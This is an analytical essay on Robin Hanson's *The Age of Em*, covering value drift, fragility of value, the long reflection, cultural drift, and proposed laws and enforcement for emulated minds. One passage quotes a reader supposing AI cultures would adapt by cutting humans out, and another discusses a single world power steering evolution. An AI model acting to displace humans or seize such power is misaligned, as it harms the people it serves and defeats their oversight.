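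This is good advice about how to reach a verdict, whatever the verdict is. Some of our horror may rest on factual mistakes. Someone who condemns the use of spurs because she imagines them terrified should think again if they aren't. Ems might also have criticisms of us that we would find hard to answer. Cora could point out that we let people die without a backup, and that most of us never discover what work we would have done best. A reader who listened to her might think better of the em world, or might understand it perfectly and still conclude that it lacked too much.

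The comparison with foragers and farmers can suggest a more ambitious argument, which Hanson doesn't spell out:

1. Foragers would have condemned farmers, and farmers would have condemned us.
2. It would have been wrong for them to prevent their successors from existing.
3. We are in the same position towards ems as they were towards us.
4. So it would be wrong for us to prevent ems from existing.

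Alexander accepts the first step, that our traditionalist ancestors would view our era with as much horror as some of us would view an em era. But the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who discusses Hanson's views in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024) and other essays in the same series, suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the ancients would be once they had thought about it.

In an October 2026 post called *Mistaking Context for Virtue*, Hanson imagines giving a large group of elites from the year 1700 today's technology, wealth and economic options, and teaching them new facts. If they came to live and judge much as we do, their disagreement with us would be shallower than it looks, because it would come mostly from their circumstances. We might then come to judge as ems do if we lived like them. That would make em values easier to understand, but it wouldn't show that those values were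 good, since people also get used to bad circumstances.

### Do past changes justify trust in future ones?

The second step is harder to defend. Most of us think the abolition of slavery was a great improvement, and we are glad that no earlier generation managed to rule it out for ever, but we are judging it by values that it helped to give us. Carlsmith points out that almost anyone is glad that nobody interfered with the process that produced their values. If we created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be glad that we hadn't made them kinder. People would approve of themselves whether their values had improved or decayed, so we can't tell from their approval which has happened.

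Carlsmith suggests asking instead whether people before the change would have accepted it after thinking it through. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery. If we could convince him that nobody is by nature another person's property, then preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. If many past changes were like that, we would have some reason to trust future changes that came about in the same way.

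Hanson can't easily use this defence, because he doesn't think past changes happened that way. In *I Fear Maladaptive Culture*, Hanson (2024) wrote that our rapid changes in cultural norms are "not mostly driven by reason". The timing gives him some support, since attitudes to slavery, war and discrimination changed at about the same time as the industrial revolution, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the smaller the part reason played in past changes, the weaker the case for trusting the next one. Carlsmith thinks Hanson wants to say both that the ancient Greeks would still be horrified by us after full reflection and that we should follow their example and leave our successors alone. Anyone who accepts both claims should expect to be horrified by their successors, even after full reflection.

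So whether it would have been wrong for our ancestors to prevent us from existing depends on the standard we use. By our values it would have been, but ems and the lovers of suffering would say the same about our preventing them. By our ancestors' values, on Hanson's account of history, it wouldn't have been. We could instead use a standard like the number of creatures who find their lives worth living, as Hanson does when he says that the em world does well by utilitarian standards. But that standard would support the em world directly, so the comparison with foragers and farmers would add nothing.

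Hanson expects ems to return to something like the values of farmers. If he is right, no one can defend em values as the next stage of moral progress. A person who trusts the future because she thinks values have improved since the farming era has reason to worry about an era that would undo the improvement.

### Alexander's defence of provincial values

Alexander is infuriated by one attitude to value drift. People say that their ancestors would have hated racial equality, open sexuality and secularism, and would have been wrong, so we should approve in advance of whatever values the future brings. Alexander once read a science fiction story with starships, alien confederations and plenty for everyone, in which rape was legal and people regarded opposition to it as bigotry. Readers were furious with the author for even speculating about this. Alexander concludes that people can cheerfully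 accept all future values because they imagine only values "slightly more progressive than ours".

Alexander is right that approving of all future values in advance is empty if the approval excludes values that sound bad. But this isn't a fair description of Hanson, and Alexander doesn't claim it is. He credits Hanson with describing a future likely to upset even people who say value drift doesn't upset them, but he is less sure that Hanson deserves credit for not being upset by it himself.

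Alexander concedes that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to a world where everyone is happy to work eighteen hours a day. But the society in *Brave New World* has ample food and full employment, and we still call it a dystopia because we care about more than material security. He then asks whether he may call his values "provincial and arbitrary" and still defend them with "any sacrifice of blood or tears".

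In his reply, Hanson says that Alexander "leans forager". He thinks Alexander dislikes civilisation moving away from how our forager ancestors lived, and doesn't think our greater numbers, comfort and lifespan make up for it. This may well explain Alexander's preferences, but it doesn't refute them. Alexander had already admitted that his values were local, and Hanson's admiration for hard-working descendants is also a product of history.

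Alexander is willing to sacrifice too much to defend his values. By the same reasoning, a forager could have killed the first farmers, and a slave owner could have fought abolition however many people died. Most people also value tolerance and think there are limits to what they may do to others who want to live differently. Someone who defends all her values has to defend those limits too, so she can't promise unlimited sacrifice, especially of other people's lives. The more modest part of Alexander's defence is sound. We can act on our values without first showing that they would convince every possible mind, just as parents can look after their child without first proving that it matters more than other children.

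### How much change could we afford?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that even small changes in values could be disastrous. If so, tolerating much drift would be dangerous. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail. He calls value fragile because it has many parts, and losing just one may ruin everything. For example, beings like us except that they never got bored might replay one perfect experience forever. Others who didn't value contact with reality might spend their lives in a pleasant simulation.

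Carlsmith reconstructs the reasoning behind this. A trait that usually accompanies something we value may not accompany it in extreme cases. Among people today, for example, long working hours may often go with a sense of purpose. If so, an employer who picked the harder-working half of a group would also get a fairly purposeful group. But if a firm searched billions of minds, and thousands of altered copies of each, for whichever worked longest, the winner might just be unable to stop. The harder the firm searched, the less reliably long hours would indicate a sense of purpose.

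Carlsmith doesn't think this shows that every goal has to be exactly right, and he points out that the argument rules out far more than Yudkowsky intends. Some of Carlsmith's friends see nothing wrong with repeating a perfect experience or living in a simulation. A future they designed would be close to worthless by Yudkowsky's standard. If tiny differences in values are enough to make a future worthless, almost everyone's ideal future would be worthless to almost everyone else. Even reading a book or falling in love could turn a person into someone her earlier self shouldn't trust. Most of us don't believe these conclusions, which suggests that we can accept a fairly wide range of values in other people.

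Yudkowsky was writing about the goals of AI systems, and the first ems would satisfy his condition better than any child does, because a copy of Cora starts with all of Cora's values. No single em would be reshaping the world to fit one goal. But firms across the em economy would together search very hard for cheap and productive workers. The fragility argument therefore gives us little reason to fear the first ems, but more reason to fear how their descendants would change over thousands of rounds of copying, especially once firms could alter minds as well as choose among them.

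### Changing minds or changing the population

When the wage for contract law was $120, Ana, Beth and Cora all practised it. Suppose Ana and Beth believed that nobody should live without free afternoons, and Cora disagreed. By the time the wage has fallen to $3, Ana and Beth have lost their jobs, and every lawyer still in the trade agrees with Cora. Support for her view among lawyers has risen from one in three to everyone, although nobody has heard a new argument and Ana and Beth haven't changed their minds.

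If Cora had persuaded the other two, their agreement would be some evidence that she was right, or at least that her view could survive criticism from people who initially rejected it. When her copies replace them, the same agreement shows only that workers with her view cost less to employ. The values of a mature em economy, which drift by selection rather than reflection, are therefore much weaker evidence of what is good than the conclusions of a long and open argument would be.

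The contrast is less sharp in practice. Arguments often spread because they suit people's interests, and selection sometimes corrects mistakes. In an em economy, a clan that wrongly believed rest was useless would do worse work and lose contracts. But Yudkowsky notes that "reality hits back" against false beliefs, not against goals. A clan that knew exactly how much rest its lawyers needed, but gave them more because it cared about them, would lose contracts too.

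We also shouldn't dismiss em values just because selection produced them. Selection gave our ancestors much of their love of children, friends and leisure, and we don't think less of these because of it. We have to judge em values by what they are. Their origin matters only because it means that the number of ems who hold them isn't evidence that they are good.

### Would resistance mean controlling our descendants?

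Hanson accuses people who want to keep future minds close to their own values of seeking too much control, and Carlsmith thinks the accusation has some merit. Few people would admire a parent who tries to dictate her great-grandchildren's beliefs. But Carlsmith argues that choosing which people will exist is different from interfering with people who already do. If a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create one person, somebody who diverts it to a button that will create a different person hasn't brainwashed anybody.

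That would cover a decision about whom to scan, but not much of what would follow. If the first em firms refused to scan people who cared nothing for their copies' welfare, they would not wrong the ems who never came to exist. Once Cora exists, though, anyone who wants to stop her values from spreading has to stop her from making copies, or stop her and her copies from altering themselves. Cora and her copies are people with plans of their own, and the restrictions would have to last as long as competition did, which typical ems might experience as a thousand years or more.

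Fear of competition can lead to much more drastic control. In an earlier essay in the series, Carlsmith quotes Alexander's claim in *Meditations on Moloch* that the only way to stop competition from eroding human values is to "install a Gardener over the entire universe". The Gardener is a version of Bostrom's singleton. Alexander knows that anyone with so much power might be another Stalin, but by the end of his essay he seems willing to take the risk. Carlsmith thinks that if we don't trust nature, markets or other minds to produce anything good, we will be tempted to want total power for ourselves or for someone with values like ours.

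The fragility of value makes this solution both more attractive and more dangerous. If small errors in values lead to a worthless future, competition is likely to produce one, but so is a gardener whose values are slightly wrong. A competitive world might at least contain many different errors. If value is robust enough for us to trust an imperfect gardener, it may also be robust enough to survive a fair amount of competition.

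Some resistance wouldn't require overriding what ems want. Carlsmith, who has also asked whether good values can compete, separates losses that all the competitors regret from losses that only some of them mind. Suppose every clan would prefer a ten-hour day to a twelve-hour one, but any clan that shortened its hours alone would be outcompeted. A rule that shortened everyone's hours would give the ems what they already wanted, and they could agree on it themselves if they had a way to enforce it.

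Resisting the loss of values is harder when one clan doesn't regret it. A clan that loves music can at first work and save as hard as its rivals, but once it starts spending its savings on concerts, it will lose ground to a clan that wants only to grow, as in Bostrom's clan model. A clan that refuses to alter its members' minds, or to threaten them, may fall behind even sooner. No bargain with the growth-loving clan would solve this, because growth is what it wants. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of restraint on such competitors, though the power needed to restrain them frightens him.

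He also warns against underestimating the worlds they would create. Even agents who cared only about growth would have to be highly intelligent, and they might keep some curiosity and cooperation because these were useful. So the case for resisting is strongest where the loss would be severe and permanent, above all if nobody conscious remained. It is much weaker for protecting our views about religion or the proper length of a working day, because ems who disagreed with us would still be there to argue about them.

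### A pause to think

Some philosophers want humanity to settle its values before it does anything irreversible. The Global Priorities Institute in Oxford described a "long reflection" of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which civilisation would work out what is ultimately of value (research agenda, quoted in MichaelA, 2020, *Quotes about the long reflection*). MacAskill has suggested perhaps a million years. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity first reduce the risk of extinction and keep it low, then reflect, and only then try to achieve its full potential. He would want people to be confident of the broad shape of their aims before each bold step, such as genetically improving human biology or letting people adopt a great variety of new biological forms. Creating ems would presumably count as such a step too.

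In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021), Hanson objects that irreversible change is normal. Many small local choices in the same direction add up, within a few decades, to changes that nobody could reverse without enormous effort. Preventing all irreversible change for centuries would mean controlling ordinary life everywhere, rather than just a few exceptional dangers such as nuclear war or pandemics, and Hanson says this would deserve to be called world government. Ord hopes for only the bare minimum of binding international rules. That might be enough to protect humanity from extinction, but Hanson is probably right that it wouldn't be enough to prevent irreversible change across a whole civilisation.

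Hanson also thinks the pause would change the people who lived through it. They would get used to a static world devoted to discussing values, and many would come to see it as proper and even ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, any small group could block it, and the pause might last forever. He quotes the writer Felix Stocker, who doubts that people could solve moral philosophy in a vacuum, and asks why anyone who could spend 10,000 years on a shared philosophy project would ever want to stop.

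This is a serious objection, but it is hard to reconcile with Hanson's advice that we try to see ems from their own point of view before we reject their world. If we follow that advice, we should do the same for the residents of an endless reflection, who would presumably enjoy their discussions, take pride in their patience and criticise us for our haste. Hanson treats their eventual approval of their world as part of the danger. He may be right, but then ems' approval of their own world can't count for much in its favour either.

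When readers discussed his criticism online, Hanson said he thought an unconstrained em age was better than endless reflection. He also doubted that any constraints people chose after reflecting would improve the em era. One reader thought *The Age of Em* described a worse society than the one Hanson was criticising. The reader also pointed out that most of human history was very static by modern standards, so people may be better suited to a static world than Hanson supposes.

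Another reader objected that a reflection lasting centuries would be useless if ems or other AI arrived before it had finished. Ems could reduce this problem by doing the thinking themselves. A team running at a million times human speed could reflect for 10,000 years in under four days. Typical ems, at a thousand times human speed, would have to hold off from irreversible changes for about ten years of their own lives, which is far more practical than 10,000. But nobody else could easily check the team's reasoning, and after so long on its own, the team's values might have drifted further than anyone's.

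A reflection might also fail because the people doing it aren't good enough at it. *The Long (Self-)Correction* proposes a long process of fixing human flaws before we build extremely powerful technologies. These flaws include having no workable moral framework and being overconfident about our philosophical ability. If this describes us fairly, we should be equally cautious about imposing our present values on ems forever and about letting competition destroy those values before we know what they are worth.

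### Hanson's fear of cultural drift

In recent years Hanson has himself become alarmed by a change in values. He argues that modern culture is drifting in a direction that could bring down our civilisation.

Hanson came to this through falling birth rates. In an interview, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he says he noticed a few years ago that standard models of economic growth imply that innovation stops if the population declines. He then looked for the causes of low fertility and found about half a dozen cultural trends that all reduced it. He concluded that so many trends had gone wrong together because humanity had broken the process that used to correct its culture.

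That process is natural selection among cultures. Hanson pictures each culture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Cultures within a certain region of this space do well enough to grow and split, while those outside it shrink and die. The region moves as technology and other conditions change, and cultures also drift on their own. Selection keeps some cultures inside the region if there are many cultures, if success and failure have large effects, and if neither the region nor the cultures move too fast. He compares this to driving, where a car stays on the road only if the driver can see and steer well enough for its speed.

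*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* summarises a talk Hanson gave in 2024. In 1700, he argued, the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures of about a thousand people each. Most lived near the edge of survival, and one that adopted harmful marriage customs would soon lose out to its neighbours. Conditions changed over about a thousand years, and people mostly tried to do as their parents had done. Since then, governments have merged peasant communities into one or two hundred nations, whose elites have come to share a single culture. Famine and war now remove far fewer cultures that make mistakes. Hanson said he was scared and that there would be "hell to pay".

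Hanson thinks some cultural evolution still works. A firm can try a new way of keeping records, and other firms can copy it if it succeeds. He worries about norms that whole nations, or the whole world, insist that everyone follow. His example is organ donation, evidently meaning paid donation, since he says only Iran allows it. If the rest of the world is wrong to forbid payment, there are very few places where anyone could find that out. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes Hanson as saying that culture "should drift into maladaption" unless it has enough variety and selection pressure relative to how fast it and its environment change.

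Hanson was still developing the argument in the autumn of 2026. He published *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift* in late September. In *Directed Culture Trials*, from October, he warns that civilisations may "keep falling and rising indefinitely" unless we find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation. While criticising our own culture in these posts, he also defended unfamiliar minds in *Don't Other AIs*, published in September.

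Hanson's account explains why a harmful norm could last a long time in a rich and uniform world, but it does less to show that weak selection caused birth rates to fall. Fertility in many countries fell within two or three generations. Selection that works over a thousand years could not have prevented such a fast decline, even with hundreds of thousands of cultures. Selection also hasn't stopped, since groups with very large families, like the Hutterites, grow relative to their neighbours in every generation. One reader of Hanson's blog raised a more basic objection, that "maladaptive" doesn't mean bad. People who have fewer children because they prefer other things may not be making any mistake about how to live.

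### Does the fear fit his tolerance of ems?

Hanson seems relaxed about em values and frightened about our own. These attitudes need not conflict, because he objects to value drift only when selection no longer corrects it, and selection among ems would be severe. The table applies his conditions to an em economy, using his own forecasts.

| | Peasants in 1700 | The world today | Ems |
|---|---|---|---|
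| Number of separate cultures | Hundreds of thousands | One or two hundred nations, with one elite culture | Perhaps a few hundred clans |
| Effect of failure | Famine, conquest or absorption | Usually mild | No work and no new copies |
| Time for the economy to double | About 1,000 years | About 15 years | About 80 years, as typical ems experience it |

The last figure follows from Hanson's assumptions that the economy doubles every month and that typical ems run at a thousand times human speed. A typical em would therefore experience a thousand months, or about 83 years, during each doubling. The em economy would look fast to humans, but ems would have more time to adapt to each doubling than we do.

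Em society might have too few cultures by Hanson's own standard. If nearly all ems descend from a few hundred people, em society would start with about as many clans as there are nations now, and he thinks the move from peasant villages to nations removed far too much variety. Clans could split into groups with different customs, but their members would still share one person's temperament and talents. Strong selection might reduce variety further. Tan (2026), in *The sterile society*, argues that intense competition rewards whatever is best at pursuing a measurable stand-in for a goal, and gradually removes the variety that long-term adaptation depends on. Tan is writing about areas such as popular culture, universities and cities, but an em economy that copied whoever earned the most this month would be an extreme case of the same process. It could become very well suited to current conditions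 and unable to cope when they changed.

Hanson has said he is a bit more optimistic about solving cultural drift if ems or broadly human-level AI arrive before our civilisation falls. Ems would remove the immediate problem, since nobody has to raise a child to get another worker or inventor. Competition among them could also restore the selection pressure he thinks human cultures have lost. One reader replied that selection can shape a culture without giving it an aim, because the cultures that firms select would also change the markets that do the selecting. Another asked why humans would want AI cultures to be more adaptive when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out.

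So Hanson's positions are consistent, but they show that he doesn't ultimately judge a culture by whether its members approve of it. Most people today approve of the norms he blames for low fertility, and he tells them they are mistaken. He cares at least as much about whether a culture can last. He has other standards too, since he has also said that the em world contains a great deal he values, probably more than our world does. But a culture can outlast a better one because its cruelty is profitable. Anyone who rejects em values can therefore agree with everything Hanson says about selection and still question whether the values it favors are good.

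Hanson's work on drift raises a problem for people who want to protect current values, because keeping ems out wouldn't preserve them. Those values have changed a great deal in the last hundred years and would go on changing, mostly without anyone choosing the direction. If Hanson is right about fertility, the people who hold them will also leave fewer and fewer descendants. Someone who opposes the em world because it would replace our values has to compare it with what would replace them otherwise, which could be the culture of whichever groups still have large families.

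## Could law change the outcome, and at what cost?

People who dislike the em economy don't have to choose between accepting it and keeping ems out. They could let ems exist and pass laws to protect them. Hanson and Hughes spent much of their 2006 debate on this. Hughes complained that Hanson described market forces as if no democracy would ever act against them. Employers already prefer workers who put in long hours, stay loyal and never organise, he said, and laws already restrain them. For ems he proposed:

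- limits on copying;
- a working week of at most 50 hours, even if everyone takes drugs to stay awake;
- a ban on drugs or chips that make workers loyal, much as earlier laws ended serfdom and company towns;
- a rule that every em keeps at least 30 per cent of her processing for "personal, non-remunerative enrichment".

Using spurs would get round some of these rules. A 50-hour limit would restrict an em who works 84 hours a week, but not a spur who lasts only two hours. The 30 per cent rule is harder to avoid. Each of Cora's spurs would have another 51 minutes to herself before she ended, so the same work would take about 43 per cent more hardware.

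Firms could get around the ban on loyalty drugs by copying people who are already loyal. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that informed consent doesn't reliably protect digital minds, because one unusually compliant individual could copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass". Cora has consented to everything, so rules against coercion wouldn't help her copies. The remaining options are rules about pay and about copying itself.

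### Higher wages, fewer ems

Hanson told Hughes that the only way to keep em wages far above the cost of hardware would be to prevent the vast majority of ems from existing. For example, if clients would hire 100,000 contract lawyers at $3 but only 1,000 at $100, a minimum wage of $100 would mean 99,000 fewer lawyers. Hughes objected that governments have raised human wages without controlling the population. He then agreed that such laws would leave less reason to make ems, and compared them to the laws that sent children to school instead of the fields, which also made children less profitable to have. Whether it counts against the law that 99,000 ems would never exist depends on one's population ethics.

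A minimum wage wouldn't stop selection either, because a single clan could fill all 1,000 jobs. Hanson pointed out that lawmakers would also have to severely limit the number of copies of each person.

A limit on copying might not by itself make ems richer. Suppose a government issues 1,000 permits for em contract lawyers, and clients will pay $100 for each lawyer's work. Cora is still willing to work for $3. If employers own the permits, they can pay her $3 and keep the other $97. She gains only if she owns the permit or the law also sets her wage.

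Taxes have a similar problem. In 1994 Hanson thought politicians would do better to tax ems and copies than to ban them, and to give the money to people who would otherwise lose out. A tax of $17 a year on each lawyer would raise the lowest wage Cora accepts from $3 to $20, but she would be no better off, because she would keep only $3 after tax. If the government divided the money equally among the lawyers, the payment would cancel the tax, and copying would push the wage back down to $3.

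The novelist David Brin, who commented on the debate, suggested making the ems' world a little dangerous and so complex that a few carefully prepared copies would do better than many. That might work if ems lived in a world of their own. But clients decide how many contract lawyers to hire, and they would still want cheap ones.

### Ten thousand hidden workers

To show how hard a minimum wage would be to enforce, Hanson imagined an em called John Smith who is starting a business that needs 10,000 workers. Hardware costs $1 a year for each em, and the law requires a wage of $100 a year. Hiring workers legally would cost John $1,000,000 a year. If he secretly ran 10,000 copies of himself instead, he would pay $10,000 a year, plus the cost of hiding the computers.

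Labour inspectors today rely partly on complaints from workers, but Hanson assumes that John's copies wouldn't complain. At first they might have little reason to. If John charged the same prices as lawful firms and shared the $990,000 he saved, each copy would get $99 on top of his hardware, as much as the law requires. The harm would come later, when other clans did the same and undercut one another until hardly anyone earned more than the cost of hardware.

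Threatening the copies with deletion might not deter them either, if they were the kind of em who makes a good spur. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that where minds will sacrifice themselves for a group, the law may have to punish whoever created them, or act against the group's goals. Here that means fining John. If inspectors catch one hidden business in a hundred each year, the fine must be at least 100 times the yearly saving to make evasion unprofitable on average. The table applies this calculation to three possible rules, leaving out the cost of hiding the computers.

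| Rule | Lawful cost of the work | Saving from hidden copies | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage of $100 | $1,000,000 | $990,000 | $99 million |
| Minimum wage of $10 | $100,000 | $90,000 | $9 million |
| 30 per cent of processing kept free, no minimum wage | about $14,300 | about $4,300 | about $430,000 |

Few businesses of this size could pay $99 million, so enforcing the $100 wage would require catching a far larger share of offenders. Hanson guessed that regulation could raise em wages to at most about ten times their unregulated level, or $10 a year instead of $1. He gave no calculation, but he was right that the more a rule costs employers, the more they will spend on evading it. Hughes's 30 per cent rule would be much easier to enforce than a comfortable wage, but still not easy, since a firm that broke it could undercut honest rivals by 30 per cent.

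Hanson thought that to stop John, governments might have to inspect every computer that could run an em at reasonable cost. Otherwise, they would have to estimate accurately how many workers any product requires, so that they could spot a firm with too few on its books. They would also have to prevent "free wage zones", which Hanson concluded would take global governance. Hughes agreed with him on this point.

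The faster economies grow, the less time there would be to negotiate a global agreement. Suppose a country with 1 per cent of the world economy ignores the rules and doubles its output every month, while output everywhere else doubles every two months. It would overtake the rest of the world combined in about 13 months. With doubling times of 18 and 36 months, it would need about 20 years. The rules would eventually have to cover space too. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a society with access to unclaimed resources there could quickly become far larger than the others.

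Hughes thought cheaper surveillance would make enforcement practical. He said he broke the speed limit every day on his way to work but had received only two tickets in ten years, because catching everyone would take far too many police. A tracker in every car could catch speeders cheaply, and voters could then decide whether they wanted the limit enforced. He granted that democracies can spend enormous sums on security and damage their own liberties in the process.

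His comparison assumes that the electorate stays roughly the same while it decides. In an em economy, a clan that broke the limit on copying would also gain voters, who could then help repeal the limit. For this reason, Bostrom and Shulman suggest restricting the political power of illegally made copies, even if they have the same moral status as anyone else.

### Who would count as poor?

Hughes also wanted to redistribute wealth, and Hanson kept asking who would give it up and who would get it. People could be human or em, rich or poor, and have many copies or few, which makes eight classes. Hughes answered, "Rich to Poor will do nicely thank you." Hanson didn't think this settled the question, because he could see at least five ways to decide who was poor.

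Suppose a human lives on $10,000 a year from her investments and needs $5,000 to survive. Ana, an em with no copies, lives on $20 a year from her savings. Cora's clan has 100,000 members who earn $3 each. Each em's hardware costs $1.

| | Income per person | Income of the whole clan | Income as a multiple of survival cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human | $10,000 | $10,000 | 2 |
| Ana | $20 | $20 | 20 |
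| Cora's clan | $3 | $300,000 | 3 |

Each Cora is the poorest person, Ana is the poorest clan, and the human is closest to being unable to survive. Hanson also asked whether a human with a rare talent and a good wage but no other wealth should count as rich.

The human could reduce her expenses by becoming an em, and both men thought that refusing would weaken her claim to assistance. Hughes compared her to someone who refuses a cure for a disability, though he disliked a future that treated everyone who stayed biological as undeserving. The comparison seems too harsh, at least early on, because the first scans would probably destroy the brain and she would be refusing something that many people regard as death.

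Hughes said he could favour a roughly equal society without working through Hanson's cases. That is reasonable as a general principle, but here the choice of measure determines who pays and who receives. A basic income for humans, funded by a tax on ems, would take from people who live on $3 and give to people who live on $10,000. In *Em Redistribution*, Hanson observes that most redistribution in history has been based on the average wealth of individuals. Governments have almost never taken from families with many descendants to give to families with few. By that precedent, Cora's copies have the strongest claim. But if every new Cora brought another payment, the clan could keep making Coras until the money ran out.

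### One vote and one budget for each clan

To get around this, a participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 18* proposed treating each copy clan as a single citizen. A clan would have one vote, one basic income and the freedom to run its own affairs, however many members it had. If the income were $1,000 a year, a clan of ten would have $100 for each member, and a clan of 100,000 would have one cent each. Making more copies would shrink each member's share without reducing any other clan's income, so nobody would have to decide how many copies were too many.

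Wages would still fall, because copies could compete for work. But a clan that stayed small could live on its payment, much as the restrained clans in Bostrom's model live on their capital. Another participant pointed out that most people would belong to the crowded clans and so would still be poor.

Others asked what would protect members from their own clan. If a clan may delete a copy without penalty, it can also threaten to delete her. The proposer suggested something like child protection services, which could move abused copies to another clan. Another question was when a copy becomes a separate person. A copy who has changed a great deal is more like a grown-up child, who would normally be free to leave home. But if leaving brought a new vote and a new income, clans would have a strong reason to split. The proposer therefore suggested a yearly quota of new clans, tied to economic growth.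 Everyone else would stay in their clan or wait in storage. So the plan avoids limiting copying only by limiting how many copies can become independent.

Voting raises a similar difficulty. If 10 trillion ems belonged to a few hundred clans, and each clan and each of 8 billion humans had one vote, ems would have almost no say in how they were governed. If each em had a vote instead, a few large clans could outvote all of humanity. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* suggests that people who copy themselves might have to share their voting power with their copies. The paper tests such rules by asking whether we would accept them for humans with the same abilities. For example, if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably ration births or require parents to post a bond large enough to meet each child's needs.

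The test supports giving Cora and a spur she made this morning one shared vote. It gives much less support to making two Coras share a vote after they have lived apart for thirty years, since nobody would make adult twins share one.

Bostrom and Shulman, who offer their propositions very tentatively, give another reason to regulate the reproduction of digital minds. Parents usually care about their children, but a firm that creates a mind for profit may not care about that mind. Bostrom and Shulman therefore want rules against creating minds that wouldn't have adequately good lives. They would try to avoid creating a mind that was likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation. Giving each clan one vote and one budget wouldn't stop a firm from making miserable ems with its own money, so someone would have to check how the ems were doing.

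### The price of enforcement

Enforcing a limit on copying would mean inspecting the inside of computers. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would need to monitor privately owned machines, since an owner could imprison or torture a digital mind without outsiders knowing. Even a lightly regulated em economy would need some of this monitoring. Hanson suggested in 1994 that ems might protect themselves from thieves with skulls that self-destruct on command, but that would not help a copy already stolen. So a government that enforced a limit on copying might need less additional surveillance than the story of John Smith suggests.

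Bostrom and Shulman describe a digital mind that could inspect computers while protecting privacy. It would get full access to a computer, report only whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memories of the visit. Everyone could check its code. But this would keep private only what the inspector had not been ordered to report. A government that could tell it to look for hidden copies could also tell it to look for dissidents. Clans might also use cryptography to hide things from it.

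Rival powers might be able to enforce common rules without merging into a single power. Bostrom and Shulman imagine "treaty bots", AI systems that carry out an agreement between parties who don't trust each other. The less skilled party could design the system and the more skilled one could inspect it, which would reduce the risk of hidden tricks. Bostrom and Shulman recognise that exact copies of a committed enforcer could uphold a tyranny as firmly as they could protect minority rights. A dictator with ems could copy the most obedient officer as often as he liked, so he wouldn't have to rely, as past dictators did, on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order.

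Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, explains why bad government would be worse under a single world power, or singleton. A badly governed state may fall behind its neighbours or be invaded, its people may leave, or reformers may learn from a better example abroad. None of this can happen under a bad singleton, and surveillance and mind control might make it permanent. Bostrom nevertheless thinks a good singleton could steer evolution away from terrible outcomes by changing which traits succeed. It could keep a variety of societies within it as a safeguard, and it might do so little that its inhabitants hardly noticed it.

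Divided power would also have dangers. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property kept happening at their usual intervals in em time, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them. At a thousand times human speed, one upheaval per century of em time would mean ten every calendar year. Humans who expected to live on their investments would need someone to protect those investments through every upheaval.

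The worst outcomes of competition and of a single unchallengeable power could both last indefinitely. Competition might produce trillions of miserable workers, or eventually no conscious minds at all. A tyranny with the same technology could cause as much misery on purpose, with no rival left to displace it. It therefore seems reckless to create such a power just to shorten the working day. Several governments could enforce something like the 30 per cent rule, and even imperfect enforcement would leave many ems better off. Preventing hidden torture is a stronger reason for inspections, but separate governments could carry those out too, as long as none sheltered the torturers.

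The permanent loss of conscious minds is the harm that could best justify a single world authority. Even Bostrom expects that danger mainly in the long run, which is a reason not to create such an authority as soon as ems arrive. But waiting is also risky, because by the time the danger was clear, the most powerful clans might be those that had gained most from unrestricted competition, and they would have to agree to the restraint.

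## How did reviewers judge The Age of Em?

A government writing laws for ems would need a forecast of how they would live, and *The Age of Em* is by far the most detailed one available. Most reviewers enjoyed the book, but they disagreed about how much of it to believe and whether the future it describes would be good. Even admirers could be harsh. Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, complained in *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (Bet On It) that the book mixed excellent points with claims that ranged "from speculative to insane". Hanson observed in *Caplan on Age of Em* that most people found his book too weird, while AI enthusiasts found it not weird enough.

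### How much can anyone forecast?

Hanson didn't expect his scenario to come true exactly. In *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg quotes him putting the chance of that at much less than one in a thousand. Hanson hoped the scenario would help people think about many similar ones. He expected his analysis to usefully inform at least 30 per cent of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and at least 10 per cent without that condition.

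If these figures are exact and the analysis is useless whenever the assumptions fail, they imply a one-in-three chance that the assumptions hold (0.1 ÷ 0.3). Hanson needn't be that confident, because some of the analysis might also apply to workers who aren't ems. Sarah O'Connor wrote in the *Financial Times* that not everyone would accept his premise. Hanson replied in *FT Reviews Age of Em* that a much lower probability could justify a book. If the world should have a hundred books about future scenarios, he said, some can be about scenarios with a 1 per cent chance of happening.

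Steven Poole, in the *Guardian*, doubted that anyone can study the future, since it either doesn't exist yet or is out of reach. Hanson replied in *Guardian on Age of Em* that the whole point of a theory is to help us learn about things for which we have no data. That is a good answer to Poole, but it doesn't settle how far ahead we can predict with social theories.

In the book, Hanson cites some successful forecasts. One later count found that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* (1967) was 80 per cent correct about computers and communication and 50 per cent correct about other technology. Another study scored a thousand published forecasts of when a technology would arrive, and found that they did significantly better than chance even 10 to 25 years ahead. Alexander replies in his *Book Review* that nearly all these forecasters looked only 10 to 30 years ahead, and that most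 predicted simple quantities rather than a whole society.

Alexander thinks only one of Hanson's examples is comparable in scope, a 1900 article in which the engineer John Watkins made 28 predictions about life a century later. Alexander judges only eight of them even somewhat correct. Watkins foresaw cameras that could send pictures across the world, but also expected strawberries as large as apples and an alphabet without C, X and Q.

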